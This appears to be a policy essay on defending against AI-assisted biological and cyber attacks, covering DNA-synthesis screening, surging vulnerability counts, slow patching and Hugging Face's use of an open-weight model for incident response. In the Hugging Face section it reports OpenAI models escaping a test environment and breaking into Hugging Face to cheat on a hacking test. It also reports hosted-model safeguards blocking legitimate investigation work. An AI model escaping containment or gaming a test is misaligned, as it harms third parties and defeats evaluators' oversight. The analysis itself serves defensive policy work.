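An attacker who gets instructions from a model still has to carry them out. For example, someone building a virus from its genetic sequence normally has to order the DNA from a manufacturer. DNA-synthesis screening checks these orders, and it works the same way whether the buyer got help from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

The company compares each DNA order with the sequences of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it finds a close match, a specialist examines the order and checks who the customer is and why they want it. The company can then fill a vaccine laboratory's order after a short delay and refuse a buyer who has no good explanation.

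In most countries this screening is voluntary, and it has failed a test much like GAO's undercover purchases of radioactive material. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and that 36 had sent them. If companies compared orders, it would be harder for a customer to avoid scrutiny by spreading purchases among them. Buyers could also avoid screening by using machines that make DNA in their own laboratories, unless the manufacturers build in similar checks.

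AI also makes screening harder. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI design tools could rewrite toxins so that screening software missed them. The software's makers issued an update that caught most of these designs. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a DNA company can apply a correction to every later order.

Cyberattacks have no single step that is as easy to guard, but defenders can still interrupt them after a break-in. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how a hacker with valid login details wiped Romania's land registry, including its backups, after failing to extort money. Official apps and websites were down for a week, and the property market came to a standstill. A second login check might have kept the hacker out, and a backup disconnected from the network would have survived. Both precautions work just as well against an attacker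 who uses AI.

### Finding flaws faster than people repair them

The NCSC's advice is harder to follow than it sounds because defenders are dealing with so many newly discovered flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 published in 2026 by 13 November. Another count gave 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searches explain most of the increase.

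Most of these flaws already existed, so the increase does not mean software has become twice as dangerous. VulnCheck also finds that the share attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. But if the share is constant and the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too:

0.014 × 48,150 ≈ 670 in 2025

0.014 × 100,222 ≈ 1,400 by mid-November 2026

Other counts give different results. Security researchers at Cisco Talos found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's catalogue rose only 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). At that pace, 2026 would end with about 210, two-thirds more than 2025.

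Zero Day Clock advises against dividing exploited flaws by published ones, partly because more organisations can now register flaws, which raises the number published but not the number exploited. The 1.4% is therefore a rough guide. All the counts show exploitation increasing, and two of them suggest that it is increasing more slowly than discovery.

When attackers exploit few flaws, defenders can choose which to fix first. Microsoft's October update covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had exploited only one of them before its release. A hospital could install the patches for its internet-facing systems first and leave the others for later. This is risky because nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose, and clinics had less than a day to react to the OpenEMR attacks.

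Repair has been slow, particularly for free software that volunteers maintain. Anthropic's public list had 217 repairs in early November, only 15 of them new since September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By the end of the month, Anthropic reported 629 repairs out of 5,087 flaws, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The public list may have been out of date. It also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026), so the true number of repairs is higher.

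Some of the reports waste the maintainers' time. Anthropic now sends unreviewed AI-written reports to projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. A volunteer who has to check all 34 has less time to repair the flaws described in the other 15.

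*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also cuts the time Anthropic gives maintainers before it publishes a flaw, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and to 45 for others. A shorter deadline pressures slow companies and warns users sooner. But if a volunteer maintainer can't meet it, attackers learn about the flaw while they can still exploit it.

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) suggests that rushed corrections are breaking systems, citing outages that hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator within about a week in November. A large bank can hire people to test and install corrections, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors. But a small clinic may not find outside help, since some security companies are turning clients away for lack of staff (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*).

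The NCSC can therefore be right that known precautions would stop nearly all these attacks, even though many organisations will not take them in time. Precautions that don't depend on finding each flaw, such as taking unnecessary systems off the internet, are especially useful to organisations with few staff.

### How an open model helped Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI switched off its models' safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. They escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

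Hugging Face wanted to use leading hosted models to investigate an attack, which meant sending them the attacker's real commands and malicious code. Uren reports that safeguards blocked the work because the providers could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware. AI agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline, identify the login details the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days. The claim is plausible because an analyst spending one minute on each event would need about 280 hours, or seven working weeks.

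Closed models carried out this attack, so a ban on open weights would not have prevented it. Such a ban could have deprived Hugging Face of the tool it used to investigate.

The case is weaker evidence that every defender needs open weights. A provider could give verified security teams a hosted model with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does. But a company would need to get approved before an attack, because it can't spend days on paperwork during one. It would also have to send the provider its logs, which may contain passwords and customer data. Running an open-weight model on its own machines avoids both problems, if the company has the hardware and someone who can operate the model.

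### Using the time before open models catch up

Open-weight models are roughly half a year behind the best closed models at hacking, but the delay helps only if defenders use it to find and fix security flaws.

Finding the flaws is only the start. Project Glasswing began in early April, so its 629 reported repairs took nearly eight months. At that average pace, repairing the rest would take:

(5,087 − 629) ÷ (629 ÷ 7.8) ≈ 55 months

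That is about nine times as long as the lag. Repairs may be going faster than this suggests, since Anthropic reported many of the flaws only recently and some repairs go unrecorded. But they would have to speed up greatly to be finished in half a year.

Publishing a correction can also reveal the flaw it fixes, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program and then attack people who have not installed the new one. Google's researchers found that hackers are getting better at using AI to do this. A hospital that waits two months to install a correction may therefore be in more danger than it was before the correction was published.

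British government departments have used the time well on at least some of their own services. Their teams used leading models to search the source code for weaknesses and work out how an attacker could combine them, then checked which findings were real. They identified 407, including some that could have let an attacker bypass a login or expose data, according to the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*. A department that controls its own software can start repairs without waiting for an outside volunteer.

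Even so, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a September warning from the NCSC's David Chismon that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's server, but a hospital that lets an agent change its systems could interrupt treatment.

### Where hardening is slow or impossible

Some computers can't be patched in time, or at all. A hospital scanner may depend on software that its manufacturer no longer supports, and replacing the machine could take years. "We can't patch everything," the NCSC's Paul Chichester said in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. The hospital can still keep the scanner off the internet and separate it from the rest of the network, so a break-in elsewhere doesn't reach it.

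This kind of defence is much harder against biological threats. The first widely tested Covid-19 vaccines reached the public in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and many countries waited much longer for supplies. That was exceptionally fast, but still longer than the half-year lag in hacking ability, though the lag in biology may differ. Developers also could not start until they knew which virus they were fighting.

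Governments can prepare in ways that don't depend on which virus is involved, such as improving ventilation, stockpiling good masks and testing sewage for signs of an outbreak. These measures would also help against natural epidemics, but they take years to put in place and would only reduce the damage.

Tse and colleagues list society's ability to withstand harm as one factor developers should consider before publishing weights. By that standard, help with making a dangerous virus needs a much stricter limit than help with finding software flaws, because a few extra months to prepare would do little to protect anyone from the virus.
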